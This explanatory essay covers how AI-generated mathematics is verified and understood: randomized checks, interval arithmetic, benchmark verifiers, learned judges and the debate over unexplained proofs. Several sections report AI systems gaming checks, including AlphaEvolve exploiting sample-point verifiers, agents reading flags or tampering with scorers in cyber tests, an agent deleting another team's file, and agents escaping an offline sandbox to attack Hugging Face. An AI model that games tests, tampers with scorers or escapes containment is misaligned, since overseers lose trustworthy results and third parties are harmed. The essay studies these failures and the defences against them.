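| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

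The test misses this error half the time, and it misses any other error at most half the time. If C is wrong in some column, changing the matching entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can't be zero for both values. Twenty independent repetitions therefore miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, whatever the matrices are.

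This guarantee depends on the optimizer not having access to r in advance. If the verifier always used (1, 1), a C with the rows (20, 21) and (43, 50) would pass every time, because its two errors cancel. Drawing r only after the candidate is fixed prevents this. The calculation must also be exact, because a verifier that allows for rounding errors may also accept small real errors.

### Conditions tested only at sample points

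*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon". For example, AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in verifiers that tested positivity only at sample points.

A verifier that tests only some points can accept a wrong answer. Suppose the task is to find the largest number c for which (x − 1/3)² − c is never negative for x between 0 and 1. The answer is 0, because the square is 0 at x = 1/3. If the verifier tests only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the closest point to 1/3 is 0.3, where the square is (1/30)², or 1/900, so it accepts c = 1/900. An optimizer that gets a higher score for a larger c will settle on that value, and its whole gain comes from the gap between two test points. Testing every thousandth reduces the false gain to 1/9,000,000 but doesn't remove it, because 1/3 is not a finite decimal.

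Exact arithmetic with fractions refutes the claim if someone thinks to test x = 1/3, where the expression is −1/900. Interval arithmetic covers all the points by calculating with ranges. If x is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4, then x − 1/3 is between −1/30 and 1/15, and its square is between 0 and 1/225. For c = 1/900, the expression is therefore between −1/900 and 1/300. This range includes negative numbers, so the verifier doesn't accept the candidate. For c = 0, the range starts at 0, and the ranges for the other nine pieces start at 0 or higher, so ten calculations prove the condition for every x. The program rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so rounding can't hide a violation.

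But interval arithmetic can reject correct candidates. If someone writes the same square as x² − (2/3)x + 1/9, the calculated range for x from 0.3 to 0.4 is −0.066 to 0.071, because the calculation treats the two x's as if they could have different values. Rewriting the formula can solve this, as can splitting the interval into smaller pieces if the expression stays away from zero.

### Twenty matching digits

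*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Some ask for an object that a program can check completely, such as three mutually orthogonal 10×10 Latin squares. Most ask for an exact formula for a number known only approximately. The verifier accepts a formula if it matches the known decimal value to 20 digits, or to as many digits as are reliable.

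Such a match is strong evidence, but Wang and colleagues treat an accepted formula as a conjecture until someone proves it, because two different numbers can agree to many digits. For example, e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, so a check to 20 significant digits would accept it as a whole number. For one integral in the benchmark, about 1.77425, GPT-5.4 Pro found a formula that agrees with the reference value to 140 digits, and the paper also gives a derivation.

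A submission can also produce the right digits without containing a formula. If the problem asks for an exact expression for an integral, for example, a program could approximate the integral numerically. The rules forbid this, and a language model inspects each submission for forbidden operations. Among the submissions that passed the numerical check, it flagged 50 by GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The same setup solved only 10 problems within the rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the inspecting model may miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but legitimate formulas, so experts checked the benchmark's six new results.

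FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has a separate verifier for each problem. According to *Open Problems*, Epoch AI removed two problems on July 31, 2026, because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". This wording suggests that Epoch AI was mainly concerned about the verifiers rejecting correct solutions. One problem asked for a surface with many singularities, which are points where it isn't smooth. The other asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting it pass through itself once.

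Wrong acceptances matter too, because some of the problems may have no solution. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the benchmark's own estimate is that 10 to 40 percent of them have none. For a problem with no solution, the share of right candidates in the acceptance formula is zero, so any acceptance would be wrong. Epoch AI records a verifier's acceptance on the problem's page but adds the solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026).

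### Agents that pass tests without doing the task

In many cybersecurity tests, an agent has to break into a system and return a secret text called a flag. Checking the flag is exact, but it doesn't show how the agent got it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 such tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating. Some agents looked up published solutions online, and others read the flag from the test system's files. Without the passes that involved cheating, the average was 26.1 percent.

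The strictest instructions listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more than before.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same problem in its own cyber tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Asking the models afterward was not a reliable check. AISI says they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and that some may have misunderstood the rules.

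In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

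Small differences between models mean little because the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1 percent, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios, so the rate at which a set of tests accepts wrong work depends heavily on which model is taking them. A low cheating rate also doesn't make the tests sound, because a long search can still find a rare exploit.

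Adding tests is not enough if the agent can access the answers or the scorer. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

A better arrangement puts the verifier where the model can't tamper with it. In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, the model and the proof checker run in separate containers, neither with network access. Only the text of the proof passes between them, so a model would gain nothing by altering its own copy of Lean. Auditors can also read the record of each run, as Kouremetis did, to find shortcuts that the final output doesn't reveal.

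### Seventy-one test cases and a counterexample

Like software tests, simulators and collections of examples cannot rule out failure on a case they haven't checked. In Bérczi's simulator-based experiments with ranking functions, AlphaEvolve found a function whose value fell as often as required on all 71 test singularities.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* reports that Bérczi formulated a conjecture based on this function and then found a counterexample to it. After Bérczi expanded the test set to 100 difficult cases, including the counterexamples, AlphaEvolve found a new function with no violations on any of them. That function is the basis of a further conjecture, which has not been proved.

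Adding cases designed to break a candidate makes the test harder, but it doesn't show how often the candidate fails on other cases. Researchers can estimate that rate with held-out data, which are cases they set aside at random and don't use in the search. A candidate that would fail on 3 percent of all cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 held-out ones, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Passing all 100 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 3 percent, at least for cases of the same kind.

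Held-out cases provide weaker evidence when they are reused. If researchers test a thousand candidates on the same 100 cases and keep the best, those cases have become part of the search, and the researchers need fresh cases to test the final candidate.

### Thirty referees for 39 submissions

People have to check a general proof themselves unless someone has written it in Lean. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research that the mathematicians have already solved with short, unpublished proofs. In the second round, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing their source, with two or three referees for each submission.

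Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, though different systems may have succeeded on different problems. Besides correctness, referees considered novelty, the quality of the writing and the accuracy of citations, and they could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Their grades give more information about a proof than a yes or no from Lean, but they are partly subjective, and the organizers would need new reviews for every new system.

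Experts can also miss errors, as they did for about a decade with Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem. Benchmarks written by experts contain mistakes too, even when the answers are known. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections to 123 problems in the benchmark's first three tiers and 12 in the fourth, and the removal of 12 others in total. More independent referees reduce the risk of missing an error, but they may all miss a subtle one. A formal proof is a stronger safeguard if someone can write it.

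### What learned judges accept

Referees can't read every candidate in a long search. A learned judge can, but its mistakes may follow no rule that anyone has written down. A simple test would have exposed the judge that accepted empty answers to mathematics problems, if someone had thought of it beforehand. AlphaEvolve also cheated by exploiting unreliable answers from cheap language models.

*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares a language model judge with an exact check in a system that generates hard problems. In one version the problems are integrals, and an answer can be checked by differentiating it. For example, x sin x + cos x is an integral of x cos x because its derivative is x cos x. For general mathematics, the system relies on the judge. The paper warns that the judge can accept subtle errors, unclear problems and outputs that exploit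 its weaknesses, so the paper claims exact validity only for the integrals.

Learned judges have nevertheless helped AI systems write strong proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used the grades to train another model to write them. It also trained the grader to report only real faults. With a lot of computing time for writing and grading, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates.

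A judge that was usually wrong could not have guided training to that level. The result fits the finding that rewards need to favor right answers only on average for training to work. It gives weaker support for relying on a judge to accept a new theorem. People can check a proof of a competition problem against known solutions, but for an open problem the judge's verdict may be the only evidence that the proof is right. Simple fixes include rejecting empty answers automatically, requiring the judge to identify the step that fails, and having people audit a sample of what it accepts.

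### A fast check for the search and a slow one for the result

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers does less harm if it only guides the search. In two-stage checking, a fast check scores every candidate, then a slow, exact check determines whether the best ones are correct.

The fast score can even measure something different from the final goal. In one problem, Georgiev and his coauthors asked AlphaEvolve to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of those that touched, because it also rewards bringing two cylinders closer before they touch.

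Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used two-stage checking to prove that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. In one of these, MAX-4-CUT, the task is to divide the points of a graph into four groups so that as many lines as possible join points in different groups. Earlier researchers had shown that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always achieve more than 98.83 percent of the best possible number. Nagda and colleagues lowered this limit to 98.7 percent.

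Proofs like this use gadgets, small structures that translate each condition of a problem already known to be hard into conditions of another problem. A standard example replaces "a or b or c" with ten conditions that each involve at most two variables, one of which is a new variable z:

- a, b, c, z
- not a or not b, not b or not c, not a or not c
- a or not z, b or not z, c or not z

The number of these ten conditions that hold depends only on z and on how many of a, b and c are true:

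| True among a, b, c | Conditions met if z is false | Conditions met if z is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |

If the original condition is true, some value of z satisfies seven of the ten, but if it is false, no value satisfies more than six. The same gadget can replace every condition in a problem of any size, so checking 16 combinations supports a theorem about all sizes. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, call this step from a finite object to a general theorem "lifting".

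The gadget that AlphaEvolve found for MAX-4-CUT is much larger. It has 19 variables with four possible values each, which gives 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, combinations. Checking them all for every candidate would have made the search too slow, so the researchers first had AlphaEvolve evolve a faster verifier. They scored each version by the size of the problems it could solve in an average of one second.

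An incorrect verifier can be much faster than a correct one, so AlphaEvolve could again score well by producing incorrect code. To guard against this, the researchers compared each verifier's answers with known answers on a varied set of test problems and had a language model judge whether the code was correct. Either check alone let incorrect verifiers through, but human inspection suggested that the two together were enough. Brute force was too slow for the largest test problems, so there the researchers compared against answers from earlier evolved verifiers. An error in one of those verifiers could therefore have passed to later ones.

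The final verifier was about 10,000 times faster than brute force, partly because it skipped groups of combinations that could not affect the result. It took about a second per gadget at the largest size, which implies that brute force would take nearly three hours. That is too long for every candidate in a search, but Nagda and colleagues did check the final gadgets by brute force, so their theorems don't depend on the fast verifier, the test problems or the language model.

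The second stage isn't always necessary. For another result in the same paper, on the traveling salesman problem, a carefully written exact verifier took only about a second, although the gadget had to meet about 11! (40 million) constraints.

A slow brute-force check can catch false results, but errors in the fast verifier can still misdirect the search. If the fast verifier wrongly rejects a good gadget, the slow check never runs on it and the mistake goes unnoticed. If the fast verifier has a flaw that the optimizer can exploit, the highest-scoring candidates may all fail the slow check. Researchers can then add those candidates to the fast verifier's tests and search again. The slow check also covers only the gadget, so people still have to verify the argument that derives a theorem from it, unless they formalize that argument too.

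## Results that are verified but not understood

A brute-force check can prove that a result is true without showing why. For example, cutting two opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A program could try every way to cover them with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares, and find that none works. If the program is correct, this proves that no such covering exists.

A short argument also proves that 31 dominoes can't cover the board. Opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes need 31 of each. Someone who knows this argument can also answer cases the program never tested, such as a 100×100 board with opposite corners removed or a board missing two other squares of the same color. If a program reported that dominoes could cover one of those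 boards, that person would know it had a bug.

### The dispute over proofs nobody can survey

Philosophers began to argue about this difference after Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-color theorem. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, trace most of the discussion to a 1979 article by Thomas Tymoczko. Tymoczko held that proofs traditionally convince people, can be written in a formal system, and are surveyable, meaning that a person can look them over and check them. The four-color proof is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime. Confidence in that part depends on facts about the machine, much as confidence in a measurement depends on facts about the instrument. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem mathematicians knew from experience instead of by reasoning alone, and that the concept of proof had to change.

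Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that a complicated proof, whether by a good mathematician or a computer, is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if a reader can't follow it. The difficulty is a reason to worry about mistakes, but it doesn't create a new kind of proof. Detlefsen and Luker accepted that running a program involves empirical assumptions, but pointed out that calculating by hand does too. Swart (1980) argued that mathematical truths don't depend on experience, however people arrive at them, but also proposed a category between conjecture and theorem.

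Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem established only by a large computation is known partly from experience, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. Later history fits this view best. Gonthier's formal proof of the four-color theorem greatly reduced the code that people have to trust, but the kernel bugs of July 2026 showed that trust in a proof assistant still depends partly on its track record.

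Some of the disagreement came from the word "survey". Secco and Pereira note that Tymoczko sometimes uses it to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes checking it step by step. They suggest using Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step mechanically, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem.

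People can verify a result without understanding it even when no computer is involved. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls reading, as a graduate student in 1985, a manuscript by Johan Håstad that proved the switching lemma, a result about simple circuits. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, but had no answer when Michael Sipser, Fortnow's advisor, asked for the intuition. Fortnow really understood the lemma only years later, after writing a different proof of it with Sophie Laplante.

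### Proof as a proxy for understanding

In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston argued that understanding is the aim of mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) recounts that he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. Thurston thought the four-color proof was controversial because people wanted to understand it as well as know that the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

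In September 2026, this view became the basis of a public protest. On September 8, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Gasarch's *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026). Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

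In their account, solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. A machine can solve such a problem without anyone gaining the insight. They also complain that companies rush to announce results without properly crediting earlier work or isolating the new ideas.

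Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum of mathematicians. Some solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers counts himself in the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong.

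But he agrees that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37, which differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6. He noticed that the differences of nth powers always end in a constant, n! (here 3! = 6). This didn't prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials much better.

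Other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. Nguyen sees building on formally verified machine proofs as an extension of this practice and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results, but objects that universities and journals have for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Doğan writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing what those institutions reward.

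In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", similar to the credit they have received for proving an open problem.

### Why the Jacobian counterexample works

Defenders of machine results can also reply that understanding usually follows, because people who know that a result is true have a reason to look for an explanation. The best example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map that can be reversed near every point but not as a whole. The short calculation that confirms this does not indicate why such a map exists.

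Ramos and colleagues date the announcement of the map to July 20, 2026. In a "digestion" of it dated the next day on What's new, Tao builds the map from the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplication sends a pair consisting of a linear polynomial L = au + bv and a quadratic one Q = cu² + duv + ev² to the cubic LQ. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L, with the product of the other two as Q. Three pairs therefore have the same product, so the product alone does not determine the pair.

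Near any one pair, however, the map can be reversed if L and Q have no common factor. A small change to L and Q moves their roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root of the product came from L. Tao rules out common factors by requiring a²e − abd + b²c = 1, because this expression, the resultant, is zero when L and Q share a factor. The condition also rules out doubling L and halving Q, which would leave the product unchanged but double the resultant.

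A pair has five coefficients, and the map should have only three inputs. The resultant condition removes one degree of freedom. Tao removes another by requiring the coefficient of u²v in the product to be 1, which means ad + bc = 1.

In this construction, the three points in the counterexample are the three ways to split a single cubic, u²v − v³/4, which equals v(u − v/2)(u + v/2):

| Point | Linear factor L | Quadratic factor Q |
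|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | v | u² − v²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | u − v/2 | uv + v²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −u − v/2 | −uv + v²/2 |

A reader can confirm that the factors in each row multiply to the same cubic. In the second row, for example, a = 1, b = −1/2, c = 0, d = 1 and e = 1/2, so the resultant is 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 = 1, as required.

The remaining difficulty is that the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, while the pairs that meet both conditions form a curved three-dimensional space inside a five-dimensional one. If a is not 0, the two conditions determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is 0, the conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e are free. Tao shows by calculation that the two cases fit together, so polynomial formulas in three coordinates describe the whole space.

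Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for this last step. The step works if one fixes the coefficient of u²v but not that of u³. Still, the explanation replaces an apparent coincidence among more than a thousand coefficients with a single surprising step. It also predicts that the determinant is constant before anyone calculates it. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations, so AI helped with the explanation as well as the discovery.

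People can still disagree about whether this is enough. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the map and calls the explanation of their coefficients an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients, up to simple changes of variable, but a calculation may not satisfy someone looking for a reason behind each number.

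### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three alternatives each. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0. If c were 0.1, every ten additional variables would double this minimum.

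OpenAI's refutation, announced on October 26, 2026, is an algorithm. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in its running time grows at most in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n). The factor after n tends to zero, so for every fixed c > 0 the algorithm takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for n = 2¹⁶ and still 0.5 for n = 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The refutation came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound.

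Explanations followed within two days. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof written for simplicity rather than the best bound. Fortnow, who had not verified the original proof, recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand the result. Less than a month later, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, posted a rough outline in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

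Researchers also extended the result quickly. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that it gives a faster way to simulate machines that can guess. For any fixed c above 0, an ordinary machine can now simulate T steps of such a machine in fewer than 2^(cT) steps, once T is large enough.

Studying a machine's result can also lead to a better one, as it did with AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method and its Nikodym sets in three dimensions. Researchers improved the Nikodym sets by using simpler surfaces. AlphaEvolve scored the sets only by size, so the score did not indicate that simpler surfaces would work better.

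### Three weeks on one proof

Specialists may have to do most of the work of explaining a result. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on October 6. The next day, Scott Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of these proofs so far. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) and earlier posts on the same blog describe what happened with one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

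The conjecture is that, for systems of equations of the form x − y = b in arithmetic modulo a large number, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent of the equations is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even if some assignment of values satisfies 99 percent. OpenAI released a Lean proof along with the paper.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. For example, it cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results. She then spent about three weeks doing almost nothing but studying the proof with several other experts and GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October, she was giving talks on its central idea, a new code that she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". She had also identified parts of the proof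 that may be useful elsewhere, such as a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

OpenAI's model used about three hours of computing on average for each problem it solved. If each result took one specialist three weeks to understand, all 372 would take about 21 years of work. Thousands of mathematicians could share that work, but only if enough of them chose to.

Anthropic handled another result differently. One of its models supplied the crucial idea for a faster solution to 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. The company let Virginia Williams and Josh Alman write and announce a digested version, in exchange for compensation, so the explanation came with the announcement. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both approaches. OpenAI's starts a race to explain messy proofs, and people may get little credit for explaining them. Anthropic's lets a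 company choose which mathematicians present its results.

### Results without an explanation

The four-color theorem is the clearest case of a result that has been verified but not fully understood. Robin Thomas, who helped simplify the proof in the 1990s, called the theorem "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. It still has no human-readable proof. Swart argued that if the computer proof explains nothing, neither does any other proof by cases, because the list of cases plays the same role whatever its length. The proof of the Robbins conjecture, by contrast, had a more accessible version within five years.

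These examples don't show how often explanations follow. The Jacobian conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis were famous, so experts dropped other work to study the results. A correct proof of an obscure statement may never attract such a reader, and if it doesn't, nobody is likely to write about that.

Two months is also too short to judge the October results. Clear versions of important proofs by humans have taken much longer to appear. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs by reading only a few randomly chosen places. Irit Dinur later found a famous simpler proof.

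In *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) presents a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and argues from the history of mathematics that such explanations might be efficiently discoverable. If so, it would be worth looking for the reason behind a surprising result even after many failures. But an explanation that a computer can find efficiently may still be too long for a person to follow.

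### Why people want an explanation

People who value understanding for its own sake can object to an unexplained result even if it is certainly true and useful. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh warns that AI could cause mathematicians to lose direct experience of mathematical understanding. Better verifiers wouldn't resolve this objection, because it isn't about errors. But it applies mainly to mathematics as an intellectual pursuit, since someone who needs to sort a list usually doesn't care why the program works.

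Understanding also helps people build on a result, but how much it helps depends on what they want to reuse. Sometimes they need only the statement. Researchers had already shown that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. A correct proof of the conjecture establishes all of those results, even if nobody understands the proof. This supports Nguyen's defense of building on verified proofs.

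Knowing only that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false is less useful. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive minimum running times for many other problems, such as finding a large group of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. Those minimums are no longer supported, but some may still be correct. To work out which of the problems have faster algorithms, researchers need the ideas in the proof.

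The medallists' concern about mass-produced answers therefore applies most strongly to methods. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He notes that people could instead leave it to AI to understand and apply the ideas. That would weaken the objection about reuse, but not the objection that understanding matters for its own sake.

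Understanding also helps people catch wrong results, as in the domino example. Experts know what should not work, so questions like Moshkovitz's about the impossibility results can expose an error. This is a reason to be cautious about proofs that nobody has formalized, such as those that OpenAI retracted because of a sign error. A Lean proof removes most doubts about the argument, but someone still has to understand the statement. For the Jacobian counterexample, that requires knowing what the conjecture says but nothing about Tao's cubics.

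### Conference rules that require an explanation

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to require evidence that authors understand their results. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. The committee also worries about the number of submissions. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 or more for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665.

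Authors may use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires them to disclose any substantive use. All listed authors must be human, and nobody may appear on more than five submissions. The papers are public and carry the authors' names.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties it had to overcome. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, so a correct proof of an important theorem could be rejected. The committee's main reason is that a conference is also a place to learn from other researchers, and a talk helps little if the speaker can't answer basic questions about the paper.

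A good video is only indirect evidence of understanding. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organize the talk, so someone could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. The committee calls the rules experiments. At the conference in June 2027, audiences will be able to question authors whose papers were accepted.
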